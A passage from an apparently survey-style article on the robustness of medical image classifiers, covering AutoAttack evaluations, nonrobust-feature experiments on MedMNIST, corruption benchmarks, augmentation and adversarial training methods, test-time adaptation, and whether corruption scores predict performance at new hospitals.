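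Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks, and an image counts in the network's favour only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss based on differences between the network's final scores, which stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by the same positive number. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 altered versions of each image.

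Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. The accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and by more than ten points for 13 classifiers. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

The table shows balanced accuracy, in per cent, for the adversarially trained networks of Mouton and colleagues, with ε = 4/255.

| Set | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Points lost |
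|---|---|---|---|
| OrganSMNIST | 73.71 | 67.88 | 5.8 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 83.68 | 73.85 | 9.8 |
| BreastMNIST | 74.75 | 64.79 | 10.0 |
| OCTMNIST | 72.60 | 59.00 | 13.6 |
| PathMNIST | 76.08 | 57.45 | 18.6 |

The standard networks got almost every image wrong under attack. Mouton and colleagues report that these networks' adversarial accuracy was at most 0.04%, but also that one of them classified a single BreastMNIST image correctly. One correct image in that small set adds at least 0.4 percentage points of balanced accuracy, so the 0.04% limit can't be right, though the error doesn't change the conclusion.

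The scores for the two-class sets, PneumoniaMNIST and BreastMNIST, are less certain. AutoAttack's score-difference loss divides by a number that depends on the third-highest class score and, in the targeted version, also on the fourth. These scores don't exist when there are only two classes, so the researchers must have changed or left out the attack that uses this loss, but their paper doesn't describe how. The remaining attacks may have missed some perturbations that cause errors.

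### A network trained on nonrobust features alone

Adversarial training may lower clean accuracy because it stops the network from using patterns that are informative but easy to alter. Ilyas and colleagues give a precise definition of such patterns. They define a feature g as any number that can be calculated from an image. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it meets the first of these conditions and robust if it meets both:

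$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,g(x)\big]\ge\rho>0\qquad\qquad\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}y\,g(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

The first condition means the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. The second means it still tends to after the most harmful allowed perturbation. For a useful nonrobust feature, the first average is positive but the second is negative.

Suppose that images of diseased tissue contain a faint chequerboard, with alternate pixels one grey level too bright and one too dark, and that healthy tissue has the reverse pattern. Each pixel also varies at random by about 30 levels, so nobody could see the chequerboard. A program can reverse the sign of every second pixel and average all 1,024 pixels of a 32 × 32 image, which reduces the random variation to 30/√1024, or about 0.94 levels. The result is on average about +1 for diseased tissue and −1 for healthy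 tissue, and its sign is correct for about 86% of images. But an attacker who may change each pixel by four levels can shift the average from +1 to −3, which makes the sign wrong more than 99.9% of the time.

Mouton and colleagues adapted an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues to find out whether medical images contain useful patterns of this kind. They trained a WRN-16-8 from random starting weights on images of 32 × 32 pixels and kept only the training images that it classified correctly. For each one, they picked a target class at random and used 100 steps of PGD to find a perturbation, within 4/255, that made the network assign the image to that class. They then relabelled the image as the target class. A chest X-ray showing pneumonia might now be labelled "normal", although a radiologist would still see the pneumonia. They trained a new network on these relabelled images and tested it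 on the clean test set with the correct labels.

The labels in the new training set look wrong to a person. If the new network can still classify clean images, it must have learned something from the perturbations.

It could do so on all five sets. On PathMNIST, the new network reached a balanced accuracy of 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST it reached 81.62%, only two points below the adversarially trained network. Ilyas and colleagues had obtained 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training.

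Mouton and colleagues used the same network design to create the perturbations and to learn from them, so their experiment doesn't show whether other designs could learn from the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on images perturbed using a ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from these images were also easier to fool with perturbations made for the ResNet-50, which suggests that different networks share some nonrobust features.

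### Objections to the experiment

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published a discussion of the original experiment. One comment, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), examines how cleanly the relabelling separates robust from non-robust features. A perturbation towards "pneumonia" may brighten a patch of lung by up to four grey levels. This is too little to change a radiologist's diagnosis, but over thousands of images, those relabelled "pneumonia" will have slightly brighter patches on average. A new network could then learn a robust feature, that brighter patches mean pneumonia. Ilyas and colleagues report that Goh obtained a small amount of accuracy on CIFAR-10 from such leakage.

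Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment whose result leakage can't easily explain. They gave all the images of one class the same new target class instead of a random one, for example relabelling every cat as a dog. The robust features in the training set then point to the wrong class, so a network that learns them will do badly on the test set. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 43.7%.

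Mouton and colleagues used random targets, so leakage may have contributed to their 59.24% on PathMNIST. Leakage would have to account for about 48 points to explain the whole result, which seems unlikely given how little Goh found. This objection probably applies less to PneumoniaMNIST. The paper describes the perturbation as switching an image from its source class to its target class, which implies that the two always differ. With only two classes, every pneumonia image would then be labelled "normal" and every normal image "pneumonia". A network that learned the visible signs from these labels would score below 50% on the test set, so 81.62% is strong evidence that the perturbations were informative.

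In the same discussion, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructed perturbations that fool one network but not others, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in one set of trained weights. This objection is more about what causes adversarial errors than about whether useful nonrobust features exist. If some of the perturbations made by Mouton and colleagues were bugs, the new network would have learned nothing from them, and its accuracy would understate how useful the nonrobust features are. But bugs could also have caused the standard networks' failure under AutoAttack, so that failure doesn't by itself show that they relied on such features.

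Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether these patterns should count as features. They used a different set of altered images, also designed by Ilyas and colleagues. To make each one, a program changes an unrelated image until a trained network's internal values for it match those for a target image. The result contains mostly nonrobust features if that network had standard training and mostly robust features if it had adversarial training. Li, Wang and colleagues trained new networks on both kinds of image, both with labels and with three methods that learn without them. They divided each score by the same method's score on ordinary images.

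On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, nonrobust features gave 0.645 of the ordinary score when the network learned from labels, but only 0.074 with contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise two altered versions of the same image as a pair. Robust features gave 0.880 with labels and 0.775 with contrastive learning. The researchers conclude that nonrobust features are more like shortcuts tied to one way of training.

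This does not contradict the medical result, because the networks of Mouton and colleagues, like most diagnostic classifiers, learn from labels. But it makes the nonrobust patterns less likely to be subtle signs of disease that doctors have overlooked. On PathMNIST, they could instead be differences in tint, since other researchers have found that the colours in its source images differ between tissue classes. If two classes differ in average tint by only two or three grey levels, a perturbation of four levels can change one class's tint to the other's. Tint would then count as a nonrobust feature, even though it comes from how the dataset was prepared rather than from the tissue.

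Robust and non-robust features may also be hard to separate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that they are entangled in trained networks, and reports as evidence that perturbations computed on robust classifiers fool other networks more effectively than those computed on standard ones. Mouton and colleagues accordingly write only that their adversarially trained models rely "primarily" on robust features.

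### Clean accuracy lost, corrupted accuracy gained

Mouton and colleagues then tested all their networks on MedMNIST-C. The table gives the balanced accuracy, in per cent, for the two datasets with the largest changes. The corrupted scores are averages over all corruptions and severities.

| Set | Training | Clean | Corrupted | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Standard | 88.55 | 24.89 | 63.7 |
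| PathMNIST | Adversarial | 76.08 | 45.78 | 30.3 |
| OCTMNIST | Standard | 82.90 | 27.72 | 55.2 |
| OCTMNIST | Adversarial | 72.60 | 60.90 | 11.7 |

On OCTMNIST, the standard network's accuracy on corrupted images was close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four classes. Adversarial training more than doubled that accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean images by 10.3 points. On PathMNIST, it lowered clean accuracy by 12.5 points and raised corrupted accuracy by 20.9. Across all five sets, clean accuracy fell by between 2 and 12 points. Corrupted accuracy rose by between 8 and 33 points on four sets and did not improve on the fifth. The AUC showed the same trends, so the standard networks had lost some of their ability to rank images, which new thresholds alone would not have restored.

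The paper does not report how much its results vary between repeated training runs, but the gains on these two sets are much larger than the usual variation, even on corrupted images.

PneumoniaMNIST is the exception. The adversarially trained network was not the best on its corrupted images, and the network trained only on nonrobust features still did well. OrganSMNIST has the same 13 corruptions and adversarial training helped there, so the choice of corruptions doesn't explain the difference. The reason must have more to do with the images or the task. The result shows that a worst-case perturbation of 4/255 can disrupt a pattern that remains useful under blur and noise.

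Mouton and colleagues also mention trust. For a CT slice of a right kidney, they computed which pixels most affected each network's answer. For the adversarially trained network, these pixels were mostly on relevant anatomy and changed little when the image was perturbed. For the standard network, they looked almost like noise and changed markedly. The comparison used only one image. The researchers also say it is unclear whether doctors would prefer a more interpretable model to a more accurate one.

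### How many images must be corrupted

Which network is better depends on how many of the images it will receive are corrupted. If the share is p, a network's overall balanced accuracy is (1 − p) times its clean score plus p times its corrupted score. The two networks are equally good at

$$p^{*}=\frac{\text{clean points lost}}{\text{clean points lost}+\text{corrupted points gained}}$$

For PathMNIST, this is 12.47 / (12.47 + 20.89), or about 37%. For OCTMNIST, it is 10.30 / (10.30 + 33.18), or about 24%. The next table shows the overall balanced accuracy, in per cent, for three shares of corrupted images.

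| Share corrupted | PathMNIST, standard | PathMNIST, adversarial | OCTMNIST, standard | OCTMNIST, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.2 | 73.1 | 77.4 | 71.4 |
| 30% | 69.5 | 67.0 | 66.3 | 69.1 |
| 50% | 56.7 | 60.9 | 55.3 | 66.8 |

The calculation assumes that every class has the same share of corrupted images. If images of very ill patients are blurred more often because these patients find it hard to keep still, the averages no longer apply. The calculation also assumes the benchmark's mix, in which all corruptions and severity levels are equally common. In a hospital, mild corruptions are probably much more common than severe ones. The standard network would then lose less, and the break-even share would be higher.

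A quarter or a third of images seems like a high share for a department that repeats its bad images. But a new scanner or a new batch of stain can alter every image at once. The choice between networks then depends on how much that particular change lowers each one's accuracy, and an average over the whole benchmark is only a rough guide to that.

The break-even share is also very sensitive to the standard network's score on corrupted images. If that network had scored 40% on corrupted PathMNIST images instead of 24.89%, adversarial training would gain only 5.8 points, and p* would rise to 68%.

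### Fine and coarse patterns

An image can be described as a sum of patterns, from coarse (low-frequency) ones, such as a pale area across half a lung, to fine (high-frequency) ones that change from one pixel to the next. Blur removes fine patterns and noise hides them, while a change in contrast mostly affects coarse patterns, which usually contain the largest differences in brightness.

In the chequerboard example, random noise of 60 grey levels per pixel would reduce accuracy from 86% to 68%. Replacing each 2 × 2 block with its average would erase the pattern and reduce accuracy to chance. Halving the contrast would not reduce accuracy, because it halves both the chequerboard and the random variation.

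A program that looks for a coarse sign might report disease if a large patch is at least 10 grey levels brighter than its surroundings. If a patch is 20 levels brighter, even the worst permitted perturbation leaves a difference of 12, so the program still reports disease. Noise also has little effect, because it averages out over a large patch. But if the contrast falls to 40% of its original level, the difference shrinks to 8 and the program misses the disease.

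If adversarial training moves a network from the first kind of pattern towards the second, it should help with some corruptions and not others. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found that this was true for photographs. Adversarial training helped with noise and blur but could reduce accuracy under fog and changes in contrast.

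The two medical sets fit this pattern loosely. Five of OCTMNIST's six corruptions remove or hide fine detail, and adversarial training gained 33 points there. On PathMNIST, where it gained 21, only four of the 11 corruptions do this, while five change brightness, contrast or saturation. This is weak evidence, because the two datasets also differ in many other ways. PneumoniaMNIST doesn't fit well, since seven of its 13 corruptions affect fine detail. A score for each corruption would test the explanation directly, but Mouton and colleagues report only averages. Adversarial training may even have lowered accuracy under some of the contrast changes, which an average would hide.

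The size of ε probably matters too. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) found that adversarial training can work well against corruptions of photographs if ε is small and chosen for that purpose. Mouton and colleagues compared limits of 4/255 and 8/255 on clean images only, and the robust networks scored slightly lower on every set with the larger limit. They did not try a smaller one. A limit of 1/255 or 2/255 might keep more of the clean accuracy and still prevent much of the loss under corruption, which would lower the break-even share.

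### Why the standard networks did so badly

The gain from adversarial training looks large partly because the standard networks' scores fell so much on corrupted images. On PathMNIST, the standard WRN-16-8 kept 28% of its clean score on corrupted images, while the ResNet-18 in *Promise and Limits of Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Medical Vision Transformers* kept about 87%. If the standard WRN-16-8 had also kept 87%, it would have scored about 77% on corrupted images, higher than the adversarially trained network scored on clean ones. Adversarial training would then have given a lower score whatever share of the test images was corrupted. However, the two tests may not have been equally hard, and the adversarially trained network would also have scored higher on an easier test.

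The two experiments' different measures explain little of the gap between 28% and 87%, because plain and balanced accuracy differ by only a few points on clean PathMNIST images. Pretraining is a more plausible cause, since the ResNet-18 started from ImageNet weights and the WRN-16-8 from random ones. However, LiteMed-ViT also started from random weights and kept 87% too, although it learned from a pretrained teacher.

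Colour augmentation could explain more. The ResNet-18 and LiteMed-ViT were both trained on PathMNIST images with randomly varied colours. A network trained without such variation can rely on tint, which several of the corruptions change. Adversarial training would also discourage reliance on tint, but it would take ten times as much computation. Colour augmentation can't explain the result on OCTMNIST, because its images are grey.

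Image size may also have mattered. If Mouton and colleagues applied Di Salvo and colleagues' corruptions directly to their 64-pixel images, blur and noise would have had more effect than in the LiteMed-ViT test, which started from 128 pixels. A test that is too severe would lower every network's score. It could also exaggerate the difference between networks if the standard one fails completely while the robust one still recognises coarse shapes.

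To separate these causes, someone would have to train a standard and an adversarially trained network, each with and without pretraining and colour augmentation, and test them all on the same corrupted files. Mouton and colleagues also acknowledge that they used artificial corruptions instead of images from other hospitals, and that they tested only one CNN at low resolution.

They most need a comparison with a network trained on corrupted images. They did not train one, and they concede that doing so might narrow the gap between standard and adversarial training. Some researchers combine adversarial training with this kind of augmentation. But blurring or brightening a training image takes far less computation than ten steps of PGD, so adversarial training would have to do clearly better than augmentation alone to justify the extra computation.

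## Training on corrupted images

Blurring some of a network's training images prepares it for blurred images and takes much less computation than adversarial training. Developers call such changes augmentation. Augmentation clearly helps against corruptions that the network has trained on, but how much it helps against others is harder to establish.

### Generic augmentation

Several popular methods come from work on photographs. MixUp blends two training images and their labels in the same proportions, so 70% of a pneumonia X-ray and 30% of a normal one make an image labelled 70% pneumonia. *CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels according to area. RandAugment applies operations such as rotation or a change in brightness, picked from a fixed list with equal probability, so developers need no separate search for the best ones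 (*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, 2022). *AugMix* (2019) sends an image through several short chains of simple operations and blends the results. It also adds a loss term that penalises the network when its predictions differ between versions of the same image.

CutMix is risky for small lesions. If a patch from a malignant image covers a quarter of a benign one, the label will be 25% malignant whether the patch contains the whole tumour or none of it.

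### Targeted augmentation

Di Salvo and colleagues augment the training images with the MedMNIST-C corruptions themselves. For each image, their program picks with equal probability among the dataset's corruptions and "no corruption", then draws the strength at random between the settings for severities 1 and 5. BloodMNIST has 11 corruptions, so about one in 12 of its training images stays clean.

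MedMNIST-C trained a ResNet-18 on each of the twelve datasets with each method, using three random seeds, and measured the AUC on the corrupted test images. It limited RandAugment to one operation per image, to match its own method, and left out AugMix because AugMix combines several chains. The table gives the AUC without augmentation and the gain from each method, all multiplied by 100. The last two columns are averages calculated from the results for each dataset.

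| Training | All sets | Four sets under 10,000 training images | Eight larger sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation (AUC) | 84.1 | 76.8 | 87.8 |
| CutMix | +1.0 | +2.5 | +0.1 |
| MixUp | +2.7 | +2.6 | +2.8 |
| RandAugment | +3.9 | +5.7 | +3.0 |
| Targeted, tested family withheld | +4.0 | +6.6 | +2.7 |
| Targeted, all corruptions | +9.2 | +12.5 | +7.6 |

The averages for CutMix and MixUp omit ChestMNIST, whose images can have several labels at once.

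For the row with +4.0, Di Salvo and colleagues withheld each family of corruptions, such as noise, in turn, training on the others and testing on the withheld one. They point out that their method still has the highest average gain under this rule, but its lead over RandAugment is only 0.1 points. RandAugment did better on six datasets and worse on five, with one tie. The test was easier for RandAugment, though, because its operations include changes in brightness and contrast, which are also among the tested corruptions.

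The small datasets gained most, but they also started lower and had more room to improve. ChestMNIST is one of the larger datasets, but its AUC started at only 66.2 and rose by 10.1 points with targeted augmentation using all corruptions. The low starting score may therefore matter as much as the number of images. Di Salvo and colleagues report these networks' scores only on corrupted images, so it is unclear whether the augmentation changed their AUC on clean images.

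### The gap between 4.0 and 9.2

More than half of the 9.2-point gain disappears when the network is tested on a corruption family it was not trained on. On TissueMNIST the gain falls from 9.3 points to 0.9, and on BreastMNIST from 12.7 to 8.5.

The larger figure is relevant to a hospital that knows its scanner produces motion blur, because the hospital can add motion blur to its training images. The smaller figure is a better guide to faults that nobody foresaw. Even for a known fault, the larger figure is probably too high, because the same code and range of settings produced both the training and the test corruptions, and blur from a real scanner will look somewhat different.

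Excluding the tested corruption by name may not keep similar images out of the training set. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on small photographs without motion blur and tested them on motion-blurred ones. Networks trained with geometric changes did much better than one trained on clean images, but colour changes gave no gain. The geometric method overlaid several shifted copies of a photograph, which looks much like motion blur.

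They then built a second version of ImageNet-C from 10 new corruptions, chosen from 30 as the least like the original ones. They measured similarity by averaging the change that each corruption causes in the last hidden layer of a trained network. They also adjusted the severities so that a network trained with ordinary augmentation did about equally badly on both versions. The table shows error rates in per cent. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images.

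| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary augmentation | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian perform almost equally well on ImageNet-C. On the dissimilar corruptions, AugMix still lowers the error by 5.3 points, but Patch Gaussian by only 1.1.

This result casts some doubt on the 4.0 gain as well. In the chest X-ray and organ sets, gamma correction is in a different family from brightness and contrast, so a network tested on gamma correction with that family withheld from training has still trained on changes that look similar. Pixelation and blur are also in separate families, although both remove fine detail. The gain on corruptions unlike any used in training could be below 4.0 on these sets.

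### Running the withheld-family test

The tester first groups the corruptions by how they look. For BloodMNIST, JPEG compression, pixelation and the two blurs could form one group because all four remove detail. The five changes in brightness, contrast and saturation could form a second group, and stain deposits and bubbles a third. The tester then trains one network for each group, using unaltered images and corruptions from the other two groups, and tests it only on the group left out. The withheld corruptions must also stay out of the validation images that determine when training stops, because otherwise they would influence which network the tester keeps.

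Two further networks provide the comparison, one trained without augmentation and one with all 11 corruptions. The table shows invented AUCs, multiplied by 100.

| Tested group | Corruptions | No augmentation | Group withheld | All used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of detail | 4 | 80 | 82 | 92 |
| Colour | 5 | 84 | 90 | 93 |
| Stain deposits and bubbles | 2 | 88 | 88 | 95 |
| Average over 11 corruptions | | 83.3 | 86.7 | 93.0 |

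Here the average gain is 9.7 points when training includes all corruptions and about 3.5 when it leaves out the group being tested. The gain varies a lot between groups. Training on the other corruptions helped with unfamiliar colours but not at all with stain deposits and bubbles, so a laboratory that expects bubbles has to include them in training.

Withholding each of the original MedMNIST-C families in turn requires training 54 networks per seed across the twelve sets, compared with 12 when every corruption is used. A developer who can't train that many can at least mark the scores for corruptions that were also in the training data, as *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) does by putting them in brackets. The paper also warns that the overlap can be hard to spot, since reducing the number of colours in an image can look like JPEG compression.

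### Adding adversarial perturbations

Augmentation alone gives little protection against deliberate tampering. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues therefore compare two ways of combining it with adversarial training: RobustAugMix, from earlier work, and their own RTDA (robust training with data augmentation). For an image x with label y, the losses are

$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{AugMix}}&=\text{CE}\big(y,f(x)\big)+\lambda\,\text{JSD}\big(f(x),f(g(x)),f(g'(x))\big)\\
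L_{\text{RobustAugMix}}&=\text{CE}\big(y,f(x)\big)+\lambda\,\text{JSD}\big(f(x),f(g(x)),f(x+\delta^{*})\big)\\
L_{\text{RTDA}}&=\text{CE}\big(y,f(x+\delta^{*})\big)+\lambda\,\text{JSD}\big(f(x),f(g(x)),f(x+\delta^{*})\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Here g(x) and g′(x) are randomly augmented versions of the image, and δ* is a perturbation found with PGD. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures disagreement between the three sets of probabilities as the mean KL divergence of each set from their average. It is zero when the three sets are identical. The weight λ sets how much agreement counts.

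RobustAugMix replaces one augmented version with the adversarial one. RTDA also applies the cross-entropy term to the adversarial image instead of the clean one. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image, 0.8 on the augmented one and 0.3 under attack. The JSD is then 0.16. With λ = 1, the RobustAugMix loss is 0.26 and the RTDA loss is 1.36. If the probability under attack fell towards zero, the RobustAugMix loss would rise only to about 0.51, while the RTDA loss would grow without limit. RTDA therefore penalises errors under attack much more heavily.

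Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tested the methods on 6,432 chest X-rays, 9,173 mammograms and the 3,119 lung ultrasound frames. They trained five networks per method for each dataset, with seven PGD steps in training and 20 in testing. They also used the Brier score to measure how well the networks handled higher contrast and, for ultrasound, lower contrast. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. They report their results in graphs and text, without tables of scores.

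On the X-rays, RTDA withstood attacks better than AugMix, RobustAugMix and simple contrast augmentation. Plain adversarial training was 3 to 5 points more accurate than RTDA under strong attacks, but it performed poorly under the contrast change. None of the methods that trained on adversarial images lost accuracy on clean X-rays.

On the mammograms, RTDA had the highest accuracy under all but the strongest attacks. Under those, its accuracy fell below 40%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing in this two-class task. Plain adversarial training was no more than 5 percentage points more accurate than standard training at most attack strengths. Its perturbations may have been too weak. They were limited to 0.15. If this is a Euclidean length on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, it allows an average change of only about 0.04 grey levels per pixel in a 1,024 × 1,024 image.

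On ultrasound, RTDA lost some accuracy on clean images and never beat plain adversarial training under attack. Under the strongest attack, it still scored above 70%, compared with about 30% for RobustAugMix. All these scores may be too high if frames from the same video were in both the training and test sets.

The contrast results give little evidence of how the methods handle unfamiliar changes, because AugMix, RobustAugMix, RTDA and simple contrast augmentation all trained on the same contrast changes used in the test. The +9.2 row for MedMNIST-C has the same limitation. Standard and adversarial training did not include these changes. Among the four methods that did, RTDA never had the best Brier score on the altered images. Contrast augmentation or AugMix did better on the X-rays, contrast augmentation on the mammograms, and AugMix and RobustAugMix on ultrasound. RTDA is therefore worth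 considering if tampering is a concern, but for contrast changes alone a simpler method did at least as well.

### Adapting a trained network to new images

Test-time adaptation adjusts a network after training, using unlabelled images from the place where it is in use. One method re-estimates the statistics for batch normalisation, which transforms each internal value v as follows:

$$v\;\mapsto\;\gamma\,\frac{v-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

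The mean μ and standard deviation σ normally come from the training images. Suppose they are 4 and 2 for one filter, and a new scanner raises all the filter's values by 2. Every normalized value comes out one standard deviation too high. Recalculating μ from a batch of the new images gives 6 and removes the error. But if the filter responds to pneumonia and every patient in the batch has it, the new mean includes that response, and subtracting the mean removes part of the evidence of pneumonia.

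*Tent* (2020) also adjusts γ and β to minimise the entropy of the predictions, −Σ p ln p, which is low when the network is confident. For example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, while 0.95 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.20. Because the method uses no labels, it makes the network more confident whether its answer is right or wrong.

Both methods need a reasonably large batch. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) tested them on corrupted photographs. With batches of 32 images, re-estimating the statistics raised mean accuracy from 68.5% to 82.3%, and Tent reached 83.8%. Re-estimation did better with larger batches, but adaptation could do harm at low severities. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), an existing method called ROID had 16.9% accuracy with four photographs per batch and 0.13% with two,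 which is about the same as guessing. That paper suggests collecting images until there are enough to adapt, but emergency patients can't wait for a batch to fill. Keeping running averages over earlier batches helps, as *Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) found with a different adaptation method.

Entropy minimisation can also fail when many images are available. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on one Camelyon17 hospital and adapted it to another. Half the patches at the new hospital showed tumour, but the network classified 85% as normal before adaptation and all of them as normal afterwards. Many tumour patches were already on the wrong side of the decision boundary, and minimising entropy pushed them further past it.

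Their remedy weights each image in inverse proportion to how often the network predicts its class. In this example, an image predicted as normal gets a weight of 1/(2 × 0.85), or 0.59, and one predicted as tumour gets 1/(2 × 0.15), or 3.33. Mean balanced accuracy across all pairs of hospitals was 87.4% without adaptation, 87.9% with Tent and 96.5% with the weights. The method also worked on one patch at a time when it used a running average of the class frequencies. However, the two classes in Camelyon17 are equally common, and in a clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, the same weights might push the network towards too many positive predictions.

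*Leveraging Pathology Co-occurrence for Test-Time Adaptation in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested six transfers between public chest X-ray collections, with 64 images per batch. The paper's own method, CoWA, gives less weight to X-rays whose predicted combination of findings is unusual. The table shows the mean AUC, multiplied by 100.

| Trained on → used on | No adaptation | New statistics | Tent | CoWA |
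|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert → MIMIC | 66.7 | 68.1 | 67.6 | 68.4 |
| NIH → MIMIC | 64.2 | 63.6 | 61.0 | 65.5 |
| CheXpert → VinDr | 80.5 | 84.6 | 74.4 | 85.6 |
| NIH → VinDr | 80.6 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 84.2 |
| CheXpert → NIH | 64.6 | 67.0 | 54.0 | 66.8 |
| NIH → CheXpert | 76.0 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 77.9 |

Tent did worse than no adaptation in three of the six transfers. New statistics improved the mean in five, but the means don't show that the AUC for pneumothorax fell sharply in the last transfer, from 71.2 to 56.7. CoWA improved every mean but still lowered that AUC to 66.1. Jeong and colleagues chose CoWA's settings from several candidates but kept the other methods' original settings, which may have favoured CoWA.

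An alternative that works on single images is to blend two models. *T3* (Imam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averages the parameters of a general pretrained model and a fine-tuned one, with a new ratio for each image that depends on how much their predictions differ. Over MedMNIST-C corruptions and unfamiliar classes, mean accuracy was about 58%, compared with 55% for the fine-tuned model alone. With the usual settings, however, the main formula only lets the fine-tuned model's share vary between one half and two thirds, before a small correction for very confident predictions.

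### Choosing a method

If a clinic can name the artefacts it expects, targeted augmentation is the best first choice. It takes about as much computation as standard training, plus the time to alter the images. If the artefacts are unknown, RandAugment is a sensible default, since it did about as well as targeted augmentation on withheld families and requires no knowledge of the machine. AugMix takes roughly three times as long as standard training because it processes three versions of each image. RTDA takes about ten times as long as standard training because it uses seven attack steps and an update on three versions. That is hard to justify unless someone has a motive to tamper with the images.

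Augmentation is especially worth trying when there are only a few hundred or a few thousand training images, and repeated training runs on a set that small take little enough compute for a full withheld-family test. With a very large set, the developer could run the test on a subset first, though the gains may differ on the full set.

Test-time adaptation suits a lasting change, such as a new scanner, better than occasional blur. Staff could collect a few hundred unlabelled images from the scanner, re-estimate the statistics once and keep the network fixed after that. They would still need some labelled images, with enough cases of each disease, to check that the adapted network is better than the old one.

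## What a corruption score says about deployment, and which tests to add

Researchers often treat a corruption score as a sign of how well a model will work in practice. *Promise and Limits of Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Medical Vision Transformers* uses MedMNIST-C to measure robustness to changes of scanner, stain batch and lighting. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero call their corruption results relevant to deployment. Both papers assume that a classifier that performs better on programmed corruptions will also perform better at a new hospital. Most of the evidence for this comes from ordinary photographs, and it is mixed.

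### Evidence from photographs

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions, including 38 corruptions and seven natural shifts. One of the natural shifts was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers collected in the same way as the original test set.

Networks that score higher on clean images usually score higher on other tests too, so Taori and colleagues removed this effect. They fitted a curve β to the standard networks, which gives the accuracy on new images to expect from a network's clean accuracy. A network's effective robustness is its actual accuracy minus the expected one:

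$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose network A scores 80% on clean images and 75% on new ones, while network B scores 90% and 76%. Suppose also that standard networks with A's clean score usually get 70% on the new images, and those with B's usually get 79%. A's effective robustness is then +5 points and B's is −3, although B is one point more accurate on the new images.

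Among networks with special robustness training or extra training data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one explained only about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation for adversarial attacks was −0.05. Accuracy on corrupted images and on new photographs can still rise together, because a better network tends to have higher accuracy on both. But clean accuracy already predicted the standard networks' accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, so the corruption score added little to the prediction.

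Some training methods did help with natural shifts. Combining two augmentation methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. Adversarial training gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points in a test with neighbouring video frames, but the adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the ordinary ResNet-50.

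Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and found that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are often strongly correlated. On small photographs with artificial fog, for example, clean accuracy explained 99% of the variation in foggy accuracy, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Gaussian noise and Camelyon17, the only medical dataset in the comparison, were exceptions. On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this spread, but strong augmentation narrowed it.

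Classifiers with higher held-out accuracy can even be less accurate at a new hospital. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks already trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data, to produce 1,000 classifiers. Within nearly every group of 100 that shared a network, classifiers with higher accuracy at the training hospitals tended to have lower accuracy at the new one. The differences at the training hospitals were small, but the pattern became clear when the researchers added a method designed to train varied classifiers. It disappeared when they pooled the ten networks and kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes, which may be why earlier studies missed it. They also found inverse relationships, to differing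 extents, on four of five other datasets.

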